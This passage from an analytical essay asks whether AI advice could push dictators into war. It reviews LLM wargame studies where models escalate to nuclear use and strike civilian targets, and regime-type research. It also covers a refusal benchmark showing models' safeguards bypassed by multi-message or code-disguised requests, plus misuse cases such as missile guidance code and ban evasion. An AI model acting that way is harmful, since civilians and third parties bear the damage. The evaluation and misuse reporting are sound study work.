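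Signalling can mean only announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. At least one side signalled in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games. Payne also gives 95 percent for tactical use, meaning nuclear strikes on military targets, but his category includes every higher step on the escalation ladder. One of those steps is threatening to destroy cities, so a side could be counted without firing a weapon. Three times in the tournament, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games in which a nuclear weapon hit a target could therefore be as low as 81 percent, which is still very high.

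Only one of the three all-out wars was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, but accidents turned both choices into all-out war.

The share of games that include nuclear use can also be much higher than the share of turns that do. The games averaged about 16 turns. If each turn independently had a 10 percent chance of nuclear use, about 81 percent of 16-turn games would include it.

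GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its games without a stated deadline and in all of its games with one. In one resource dispute, it was losing on the last turn and attacked, writing in its reasoning that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the story, because the scenarios with deadlines also described graver dangers.

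Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, tested eight models without an opponent or a score. They asked the models what a state should do in 151 written scenarios. They varied the state and the wording, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half the scenarios were crises with five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force.

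The models chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of their answers to these crises, compared with 40 percent if they had picked at random. Almost all of the models' nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent.

These results suggest much less escalation than Payne's, although both studies included GPT-5.2. The difference is a good reason not to treat either percentage as a fixed property of a model. Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions, whereas Payne's models faced an opponent that could punish restraint over many turns.

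A model's country of origin did not reliably predict its choices. Zhipu's GLM and DeepSeek threatened nuclear force most often, and Chinese army units have sought both companies' models. But Baidu's ERNIE, also Chinese, chose nuclear options least often. An army could therefore get different advice by switching to another domestic supplier.

All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. The researchers had shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the disagreement may come from the order. Either way, an officer who wants a particular recommendation could keep asking. If a model recommends a threat one time in five, the chance of getting that recommendation at least once in five attempts is

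1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

The officer could then show his superior only the answer he liked. The model's inconsistency would have the same effect as flattery, even though the model had not flattered anyone.

Models are also inconsistent in free-form answers. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that rewording a prompt, or running it again, changed the decisions. One answer recommended both urgent diplomacy and more ships and aircraft for the task force, so a ruler could take whichever half suited him. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recalls King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire.

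### Strikes on hospitals and power stations

Once a war has begun, escalation can also mean attacking targets that armies are supposed to spare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to measure this. In 90 simulations, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 or Llama 3.1 controlled six invented nations in an air war lasting 14 turns. Each nation chose three of 30 actions per turn.

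Drinkall measured legal risk by counting strikes forbidden by the laws of war, those on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. He separately counted strikes that may be lawful, those on places with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations. To measure moral harm, he gave each kind of target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three past attacks. A bridge counted as 5 deaths and a residential city as 221.

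| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes | Average dual-use strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Chance could explain the differences in dual-use strikes, but it probably doesn't explain why Llama struck civilian targets more often than Gemini. Average expected deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models accepted more harm as the war went on.

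Half of the 30 available actions were air or missile strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. But the available actions don't fully explain the models' choices. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, so if six nations had each chosen three actions at random on each of 14 turns, about 42 of their 252 choices would have been such strikes. Even Llama made fewer than four, so the models mostly avoided civilian targets, though not reliably enough for an army that meant to obey the law. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, so we can't tell from his study whether officers would have done better.

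### Human players and human decision-makers

Two comparisons of people and models reached different results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts and, separately, a set of models play through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, depending on the model and its instructions.

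In the other comparison, the people were more aggressive than the AI. *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis, hosted by George Mason University in December 2023. The human team playing the American National Security Council tried to shape and coerce China's actions, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive. This was a single event with early models, but it shows that models are not always more aggressive than people. If the human team had followed the AI's advice, it might have escalated less.

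Neither comparison measured how advice changes a person's decision. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) came closer. It reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China and Russia, tried to identify aircraft with help from a human analyst or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, while those with none were slightly averse to it. The experiment tested trust in a narrow task, and someone who accepts an AI system's identification of a blurry aircraft may still reject its advice to invade.

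CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran crisis games with experienced national security professionals in early 2023 and varied what they knew about a rival's AI. That knowledge could also affect escalation, since a government may fear an opponent whose machines react quickly, but this differs from the effect of an AI recommending an attack to its own side.

In the closest experiment on advice to a superior, reported in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a fictional corporate vice-president on where to invest. When he wanted to put more money into his earlier choice, the model supported him in 5.6 percent of 500 cases after good results and in none of 500 cases after bad ones. A ruler whose invasion has stalled faces a similar choice between sending more troops and ending the invasion. If models behaved the same way in war, they could restrain him. But the vice-president could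 not punish anybody, and no real person had to decide whether to take the advice.

### Why a result might not leave the simulation

Payne's rules gave models a reason to escalate. The player who took the more escalatory action won territory, so a player who made a concession would normally fall further behind. Armies wore down under the rules, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In the earlier example, the ruler attacked if he thought his chance of winning was above 0.55. If war did him no damage, he would attack above 0.40. Some of a model's apparent preference for war may be a sensible response to a game that penalizes war lightly.

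Scoring can't fully explain the escalation, because models also escalated in Rivera and colleagues' game, which had no such prize. Payne's three models also played differently from one another under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

The wording of the prompts also affected the results. Payne told some leaders that the chance to act "may not come again" and others that their own regime would fall. Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike, which raised the rate of nuclear options in three of eight models. These prompts aren't necessarily unrealistic, since people would use alarming language in a real crisis too. But researchers can't use a rate measured with one wording to predict how often the model will escalate with another.

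Payne suggests that human restraint about nuclear weapons may rest partly on fear, which models may lack. That might make models more dangerous advisers than people, or it might matter little, because the ruler would still be afraid. Simulations also limit the comparison between models and people, because human players know that nobody will die.

Models change quickly, so a result about GPT-5.2 may not apply to its successors. Rivera and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the three he tested. Test results may stay relevant for longer in an army that has installed an open-weight model on a closed network and cannot easily replace it.

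Probasco, Burtell and colleagues warn that AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike those they were trained on. They point out that programs which had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. An invasion would change much more than those habits, so a system advising on one could fail in the same way.

### What a real staff could inherit

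When a ruler's staff asks a model for courses of action, the staff has to decide what counts as one, and the list can favour force before the ruler sees it. Suppose he believes he has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so attacking is worth 45 to him. Staying at peace is worth 40, and his neighbour would offer a deal worth 50. If the list includes the deal, he negotiates. If the model drafts four military options and leaves out the deal, he attacks, even if every figure on the list is correct.

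Adding a peaceful option to the list may not be enough to make a model choose it. Payne's menu contained eight concessions that no model ever chose, though they had little reason to under his scoring. Jensen and colleagues recommend checking whether a fixed list omits answers that models would otherwise give. A staff could check this by asking for options without providing a list, and could also require at least one option that involves no force.

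Deadlines could also affect real military advice. An officer who wants an attack might write in his prompt that the neighbour's new air defences will be ready in 12 days. GPT-5.2's results suggest that such a sentence could change the recommendation a good deal. Another officer could ask the same question without the date and compare the answers to see how much the deadline affected the advice, which is useful even if the deadline is real.

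Most armies that buy planning software say that a human will make the decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some commitment to this for nuclear weapons. But a ruler who makes every decision himself can still be choosing from a list of options that a model wrote.

### Would a dictatorship change the result?

None of these experiments varied the type of regime while holding everything else constant. Payne's experiment unintentionally came fairly close. One of his fictional states had an elected president with a moderate tolerance for risk, and the other had a party leader whom the instructions described as unpredictable and ambitious. All three models played both roles and kept their distinctive patterns of play in each. But the states also had different armies and arsenals, so the games can't isolate the effect of having a party leader in charge.

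His scenario about regime survival is the closest to a dictator's position, because the leader learns that defeat means prison or execution for the leadership. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games in this scenario. It also used them in the other scenarios with deadlines, so the threat to the regime may have had no effect.

Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in the same crisis. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea than when advising any other country. This could reflect a reasonable view of North Korea's weak conventional forces, or the models may have learned from news stories that North Korea makes nuclear threats. The researchers say their design doesn't let them judge whether the differences are strategically appropriate. If the news stories are the reason, North Korean staff using such a model might get advice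 based on their country's reputation.

Autocracy alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. In an earlier benchmark, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. That benchmark tested older models on general foreign policy rather than nuclear crises. Both studies suggest that the advice depends on which country is named, but together they don't show a consistent effect of dictatorship.

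Lamparth and colleagues told models to simulate players with extreme traits, including pacifists and aggressive sociopaths, and the results didn't differ significantly. Real pacifists and sociopaths would presumably make different decisions about war, so models of that generation were poor stand-ins for particular leaders. Newer models at least refer to the personality they are given. In Payne's games, for example, Gemini's output described its leader's reputation for unpredictability as a tool, but nobody has shown that such a model could predict what Kim Jong Un would do.

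The biggest gap in the evidence is that no experiment has compared a model's influence on leaders whose human advisers can safely contradict them with its influence on leaders whose advisers cannot. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate a team's discussion, the simulated experts maintained what the researchers called "farcical harmony". A dictator's war council might show similar harmony, but because its members are afraid to disagree.

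### An experiment with advisers who can be punished

Such an experiment would need human rulers and human advisers. Researchers could form teams of five retired officers and officials. One member would rule a fictional state, and the others would advise him on the army, intelligence, diplomacy and money. The attack would have an even chance of success, with the same prize and costs as in the earlier example, so a well-informed ruler would not order it. The list of actions would have as many steps towards peace as towards war.

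In half the teams, the ruler could dismiss an adviser, who would then lose his fee. In the other half, the fees would be guaranteed. Half the teams in each group would also receive a model's assessment and proposed options. Referees who didn't know which teams had used a model would record how far the ruler escalated and whether anyone objected. A further round could replace the ruler's sole decision with a majority vote, to separate the effect of one-person rule from the effect of fear among advisers.

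The important result would be whether the model's effect differed between the safe teams and the frightened ones. Suppose 30 percent of rulers attack in three of the four groups, but 50 percent do so where a model is present and advisers can be punished. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, each group would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² = 173 teams

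Four groups would need 692 teams, or 3,460 people, far more than researchers can recruit for most wargames. Researchers could save money by hiring the same trained advisers for many games and recruiting new people only to play the rulers. They could then study the ruler's decision but not the advisers' fear, because hired advisers following a script have nothing to lose.

If the model made attacks more common only among the frightened teams, tests of models playing alone would have missed the main danger. It could also make attacks rarer among those teams, because a ruler can't frighten a model into agreeing with him. In that case, a dictator might be safer with the model advising him than with four generals who stay silent.

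## Does one-person rule make a state more aggressive?

Political scientists have counted the conflicts that different kinds of regime start, and regimes ruled by one person start more than most others do. The reason affects how much AI could help, because better advice could correct a ruler's mistaken estimate of his army but could not make him suffer the consequences of a war.

### Machines, juntas, bosses and strongmen

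Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, sorted autocracies by whether people inside the regime can hold the leader accountable and whether its rulers are civilians or military officers. Her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) gives the resulting four types short names and adds evidence on who wins. She studied regimes that existed between 1946 and 1999 and measured aggression by militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another, so most of her cases fall well short of war. The table gives her results as summarised by Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*.

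| Type | Who can remove the leader | Starts disputes, compared with democracies | Results of the conflicts it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Other civilian leaders | About as often | Wins about as often as democracies |
| Junta | Other officers | More often | No clear difference |
| Boss (a civilian) | Nobody, reliably | More often | Loses more often |
| Strongman (an officer) | Nobody, reliably | More often, and slightly more than bosses | Loses more often |

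Bosses and strongmen, both personalist dictators, were far more likely than constrained leaders to stay in power after a defeat. The leader of a party machine can expect his colleagues to replace him if he loses a war, so he has reason to avoid wars he might lose.

A personalist regime can start disputes more often than a machine and still start them rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a dispute with a particular neighbour, and a personalist regime has a 2 percent chance. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one dispute is 18 percent for the machine and 33 percent for the personalist regime. That difference would matter a great deal to the neighbour, but the personalist ruler would still start no dispute with it in 98 years out of 100. Regime type therefore can't explain why a dictator attacks in one year and not another, which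 is one of Hein Goemans's criticisms in the roundtable.

### Doubts about the statistics

Goemans also objects to how Weeks counted her observations. Her data contain a row for each possible attacker and target in each year, so a dictator who rules for 20 years and could threaten 100 countries accounts for 2,000 rows. Because those rows all describe one man running one regime, their number can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Statistical corrections help, but the number of dictators remains small.

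Conflict could also lead to one-person rule. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of a civil conflict temporarily changes what a regime's elites want and are able to do, which lets a dictator take more power. If foreign conflicts have a similar effect, some dictators are unconstrained because their countries were already fighting. Being in a dangerous region could also lead to both conflict and one-person rule, especially where military officers are in charge.

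Alexander Downes, another of the roundtable's reviewers, thinks the four types leave out civilian governments that don't control their armies. In 1931 Japanese officers started a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and he couldn't stop them. Egypt in 1967 is a harder case for the theory, because Weeks counts President Nasser as a strongman. In the account Downes prefers, Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him and whose officers had deceived him about the army's readiness. If that account is right, outsiders can think a ruler has full control when he is losing it.

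People who can remove a leader don't always restrain him, either. Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza argue that a leader who already expects to lose power may gamble on a war, because victory could keep him in office and defeat would remove him from a job he expected to lose anyway. Under the earlier decision rule, the threat of losing power makes peace worth less to him.

None of these objections removes the basic pattern, but they make it unwise to predict much about a particular country, such as China, from its category. Dan Reiter, who introduced the roundtable, noted in 2016 that Weeks generally classed China after 1976 as a machine, which would make it unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. *Checks and Balances*, a teaching text that reuses her data, also gives contemporary China as a good example of an autocracy with several centres of power. That is hard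 to reconcile with Egorov and Sonin's description of a paramount leader without limits, or with Xi's purge of his top commanders. If China has moved from a machine to one-person rule, Weeks's results are much less reassuring about it than they were in 2016.

Research on nuclear technology comes closest to testing how a new capability affects different regimes. Studies have disagreed about whether states start more conflicts when they are able to build nuclear weapons but have not done so. *When personalism matters* (2024) finds that personalist regimes account for the link between this ability and starting conflicts, so studies that ignored regime type could easily miss it. AI might likewise make personalist rulers more aggressive while having little effect on others. But the link may also arise because aggressive rulers seek nuclear technology, and the same could be true of military AI.

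### Who pays for the war, and who wants it

One-person rule could make a state aggressive because nobody can stop the ruler, or because it brings aggressive people to power. Weeks's explanation includes both causes, which are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same decision.

In the original example, a war costs 15 and the ruler bears all of it. Suppose instead that he bears only 5, while soldiers, taxpayers and bereaved families bear the other 10. Under the decision rule, with an even chance of victory, attacking is worth 50 − 5 = 45 to him. That is more than the 40 he has at peace, so he attacks without having misjudged anything, even though the war is worth only 35 once everyone's costs are included.

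The next table adds two rulers. One expects to survive a defeat and keep something worth 20. The other enjoys conquest and values the prize at 120.

| Ruler | Value of attacking at even odds | Chance of victory above which he attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bears the full cost | 35 | 0.55 |
| Bears 5 of the 15 | 45 | 0.45 |
| Keeps 20 after a defeat | 45 | 0.44 |
| Values the prize at 120 | 45 | 0.46 |

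An outside observer could not tell the last three rulers apart, and an honest adviser would have little effect on any of them. Accurate advice restrained the overconfident ruler in the earlier example because he bore the full cost of war. If he bears only 5, correcting his estimate from 0.65 to 0.50 reduces the value of attacking from 60 to 45, and he still attacks. Whether AI can keep dictators out of bad wars by telling them the truth therefore depends heavily on how much of the cost they bear.

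A different literature covers the taste for conquest in the table's last row. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of history's greatest catastrophes. They worry that such people could worsen international conflict and, with advanced technology, do far greater harm. EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* adds that people with these traits seem more likely than average to reach positions of power. Competition for power in a dictatorship would plausibly favour them, since being willing to imprison rivals may help a person win.

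The evidence that dictatorships select aggressive leaders is weaker than the examples suggest. Stalin never took a personality test, and historians can hardly judge a ruler's character independently of how many people they know he killed. Voters in democracies can also select for some of the same traits. Laustsen and van Vugt (2025), in *Cross cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences*, report that people in different countries prefer more dominant leaders when their group faces conflict.

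Researchers could separate the effect of a leader's personality from the effect of having few limits on his power by following one leader as those limits disappear. His personality would stay roughly the same, so a rise in aggression would point to the missing limits. But he would also grow older and possibly more isolated, and his army might grow stronger, so these changes could also explain the rise.

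The two causes need different remedies. Keeping cruel people out of office would help only with the ruler who enjoys conquest. A veto held by the people who bear all of a war's losses would stop all three rulers, because those people compare 35 with 40, but a truthful AI system has no such veto.

### Armies built to prevent coups

A ruler can weaken his own army by removing other people's power to stop him. Scholars call the measures a leader takes to keep his own officers from overthrowing him "coup-proofing". He may favour loyal commanders, maintain rival forces, stop neighbouring units from talking to each other and forbid realistic training. Powell (2017) reviews studies which find that coup-proofing makes coups less likely but substantially weakens armies.

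Talmadge (2015), in *The Dictator's Army*, explains battlefield performance by how an army promotes officers, trains, arranges its command and handles information. Regimes that fear coups tend to adopt practices in these areas that waste their military power, which helps explain why some states with plenty of money and soldiers still fight badly. Talmadge (2018), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, finds initial support for the idea that the threats a regime faces determine how it organises its army.

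Dictators can change these practices when they fear a foreign enemy enough. In Talmadge's account of the Iran–Iraq War, Saddam Hussein's army fought poorly for years. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let selected units train properly and gave their commanders more freedom, and in 1988 those units won a series of battles. He evidently could have improved his army earlier but chose not to.

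AI could help with some of Talmadge's four practices but not others. Simulators could improve training, and software could move information faster. But a system that coordinates a whole campaign needs units to share their positions and plans, which a coup-proofing ruler forbids. He could buy the software and cripple it by giving each commander access only to his own brigade. Or he might decide that AI monitoring had made coups so unlikely that he could safely promote able officers again. The neighbour should worry more about the second possibility, because the army would get better officers as well as better software.

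War can also protect a ruler from coups by his officers. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that coup risk falls during long wars between states because, they argue, plotters have fewer chances to organise. If that safety were worth 6 to the ruler in the original example, attacking at even odds would be worth 41, just enough to make him attack. A ruler who expects to win in a week can't count on this benefit, though he may discover it if the war drags on.

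### Saddam Hussein before 2003

In early 2003 Saddam Hussein had to decide how far to give in to an American government that was threatening to invade, not whether to attack anyone. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray reconstructed his thinking from captured documents and interviews with his former officials.

Some of Saddam's errors came from inaccurate reports. Officials in charge of weapons projects claimed progress they had not made, and commanders overstated the condition of their units. Saddam was largely responsible for this because he had punished unwelcome advice for decades.

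Saddam's worst error was to believe, with some evidence, that France and Russia would prevent an invasion, and that if the Americans came anyway they would stop short of Baghdad, as they had in 1991. He considered an uprising at home the greater danger and kept bridges intact so that his troops could reach and suppress one. Charles Duelfer's 2004 report for the CIA found that Iraq no longer had stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but that Saddam had wanted Iran to remain unsure about this. His efforts to keep Iran unsure also helped persuade the Americans that Iraq still had such weapons.

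The lack of constraint on Saddam Hussein also harmed Iraq's military planning. In December 2002, commanders of the Republican Guard, his best troops, learned of a new plan to defend Baghdad in concentric rings. General Raad al-Hamdani objected that it would not work and was told that Saddam had already approved it.

A candid AI system could have compared the readiness reports with supply records. It might also have pointed out that the American government now openly wanted to remove Saddam, which had not been its declared aim in 1991. But al-Hamdani was candid too, and his objection changed nothing. Even if Saddam had accepted the warning, he would have had few good alternatives. In March 2003 President Bush gave him 48 hours to leave the country, and exile could have ended in a trial or an assassination. AI might have helped Iraq defend Baghdad better, but it is much less likely to have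 prevented the war.

### Putin in 2022

For some time, Russia could be called a personalist dictatorship only with qualifications, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Policy World Meets Academia* uses "arguably" and "to some degree". By February 2022 there was little sign that anyone could overrule Putin. Three days before the invasion, state television showed him questioning his security council one by one about recognising two separatist regions of Ukraine. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then endorsed annexing the regions, although Putin had asked about recognising them.

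Very few people planned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues report in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) that Russian tactical units received their orders only hours before they crossed the border. The secrecy helped preserve surprise, but it also meant that the officers who knew most about fuel and tyres had no chance to object.

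It is hard to tell how much of Putin's misjudgment about Ukraine came from bad reports. In March 2022 the White House said that his advisers were too afraid to tell him how badly his army was doing, but this was an adversary's assessment and concerned the weeks after he decided to invade. A pre-war poll of Ukrainians by a firm with FSB ties suggests that someone in the Russian system had accurate information.

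Putin's beliefs are easier to document because in July 2021 he published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. A poll can show that Ukrainians disagree, but someone who holds this belief can reply that the Ukrainian government has misled them.

Candid advice was also publicly available. On 3 February 2022, three weeks before the invasion, Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel who had served on the General Staff, warned in a Russian military weekly that Ukraine would not collapse quickly, that its people would resist and that the West would send it weapons. An AI system giving Putin the same warning at that point would have repeated what a former staff officer had already published.

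An honest AI system might also have been wrong. Many Western analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. A model trained on the best published analysis would probably have given Putin a high chance of taking the capital. Dartmouth's Dickey Center observed that early commentary stressed Russian superiority, although countries have historically varied a lot in how well they turn resources into fighting power. To avoid this mistake, a model would have needed to give the research on coup-proofing more weight than most experts did.

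Putin's case fits the cost-bearing example fairly well, because other people died in the war while he stayed in office, even after the attempt to take Kyiv failed and the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in June 2023. Lack of constraint and a fixed belief seem to explain more than bad reports do. But Saddam and Putin are famous because their decisions went badly. Rulers who heeded an honest adviser's warning and didn't go to war are much harder to find, so these two cases can't show how often honest advice prevents a war.

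### The same danger in democracies

Elected leaders also start wars on false beliefs, and many of the problems with AI advice do not depend on dictatorship. Erskine and Miller (2026) argue in *Computer says, "war"* that AI will increasingly influence governments' decisions to go to war. An automated defence could start a conflict by responding to an attack, or leaders could act on a prediction from a decision-support system. Erskine and Miller report that contractors have tested machine learning for predicting an adversary's aggression.

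Erskine and Miller worry mainly that models write so fluently that leaders will credit them with judgement. A president who believes a system has weighed the evidence and the ethics may accept its recommendation more readily and feel less responsible for the result. They call direct AI contributions to these decisions "imminent and inevitable", but concede that the argument remains speculative.

The Iran war is the clearest documented American case, but the evidence concerns how the war was fought and does not show that AI influenced the decision to start it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large amounts of data, according to Arab News. He said that the tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always decide what to shoot. The United States has not disclosed whether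 AI played any part in its strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed at least 168 people, most of them children.

Democratic leaders also have biases. The University of Toronto's *A new book asks* describes the political scientist Madison Schramm's argument that leaders of liberal democracies see dictators as the opposite of themselves, with Hitler as the archetype. A leader who already thinks this way could use a flattering AI adviser to confirm it. In the mathematical model in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025), democratic leaders generally avoid disputes but gamble on them when they are at high risk of losing office.

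In a democracy, other people can interfere with the leader's decision. In the cost-bearing example, the leader attacked because he ignored 10 of the 15 in costs. A legislature that answers to the soldiers' families counts all 15, gets 35, and votes no. In August 2013 the British House of Commons rejected military action against Syria by 285 votes to 272, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result.

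But a legislature can count the losses correctly and still approve a bad war if the government misleads it about the facts. If its members believe that the chance of success is 0.65, their calculation gives 50 and they vote yes. In October 2002 the American Congress authorised force against Iraq, largely based on intelligence about weapons that Iraq did not have. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary of the main intelligence estimate, which ran to more than 90 pages and included dissenting views. An AI model can now write such a summary in seconds, which gives busy legislators even less reason to open the full document.

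Courts have mostly left decisions about going to war to others. In March 2003 a federal appeals court in Boston dismissed a suit by soldiers, soldiers' parents and members of Congress who wanted to prevent the invasion of Iraq. Germany's constitutional court went further in 1994, ruling that the government needs parliament's approval to send armed forces into operations abroad. The ruling kept the chancellor from deciding alone, though the court did not judge whether any war was wise.

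A free press can correct what legislators believe about the facts, though often late. In 2004 the *New York Times* admitted that some of its reporting on Iraqi weapons had not been rigorous enough. The Israeli outlet +972 revealed, but only months into the war, how the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to generate long lists of targets in Gaza, reportedly with only cursory human checks. A journalist who published a similar report about the army in Russia would risk prison.

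These checks reduce the danger in a democracy, but secrecy can remove much of that advantage. Erskine and Miller point out that governments discuss war behind closed doors, which hides any AI system they consult. If a president tells Congress that a classified model gives an attack a 65 percent chance of success, its members cannot know whether an aide asked the model five times and kept the most favorable answer. Unlike a dictator's subordinates, however, they can safely demand to see every answer.

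## Can companies and other governments restrain a dictator's use of AI?

A dictator whose own officials can't stop him may still depend on foreigners for his AI. American companies build the most capable models, and Nvidia, also American, designs most of the advanced chips used to train and run such models. Companies can close his accounts or train models to refuse his requests, and governments can block exports or negotiate limits with him. These measures can delay him and raise his costs, but there is no public evidence that any of them has kept a ruler from starting a war.

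### Models that refuse

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and instructs the model not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The tests of legitimacy include whether the person gains power through a fair process and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account. OpenAI's published rules forbid using its models to erode participation in civic processes. On the third view, AI replaces the people who can refuse an order, but a model that followed these rules could refuse too.

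*The Dictatorship Eval* is the most direct test of whether models do refuse. In March 2026 Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, tested five models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian regimes, such as building a mass surveillance system or spreading disinformation. The requests had six levels of difficulty, from an open demand to a routine change to a program that plainly served repression. Other models graded each answer out of 5, and Hall counted a score of 4 or more as resistance.

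Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When Hall spread a request over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time. When he hid the purpose in computer code, all five models complied almost every time. For example, GPT-5.4 refused to build a facial recognition system for identifying protest organisers, but fixed a bug in a social credit database without objecting to its purpose.

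Hall reviewed the grading himself and thought it was good, but he had not yet checked a sample against human raters when he published the results. Anthropic has since used the test both to train and to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems. A high score on scenarios used in training is weaker evidence of how a model will handle new requests, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

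*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. The models refused 24 percent of requests to take power from another party, and 41 percent when that party was a whole society. Half the models were Chinese, and the researchers detected no overall difference between Chinese and American ones, so DeepSeek's compliance in Hall's test is a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

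A ruler also needs only one capable model that will help. Suppose three models each independently refuse a request nine times in ten. If he tries all three, he gets help 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³). Adding a fourth model that refuses twice in ten raises his chance to 85 percent.

It is harder for an AI model to refuse war planning than repression, because attackers and defenders need many of the same calculations. A model that refused them all would also be useless to a country defending itself. Hall accepts that a powerful official will always find a way around a model's guardrails. He wants institutions outside the model to restrain such people, though in a personalist dictatorship those institutions would have to be foreign.

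### Closed accounts

Companies that run models on their own computers can also watch for misuse and ban users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them involved software for conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

A cell in northern Yemen had three weapons programmes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missile designs that included a hypersonic glide vehicle. The cell used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance and control code. It test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic banned the accounts and found no evidence that the cell had fielded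 a working weapon, Arab News reports. The ban may have slowed the work, but the cell had already test-fired a rocket by then and had had time to copy the code it wanted.

Another case is closer to advising a ruler. A user in China, who claimed to lead a team of three defence intelligence writers, used Claude to help with briefings on foreign microwave weapons. Anthropic says the briefings were meant for senior party, military or state security leaders, but doesn't say whether any leader read them. They were about a type of weapon, not whether to go to war. But the case shows how an American model's work could reach an authoritarian leadership under a human author's name, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China.

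Bans are also easy to evade. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists, some with military ties, access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and later routed the platform's biology questions to more permissive models from other companies.

### The June 2026 order

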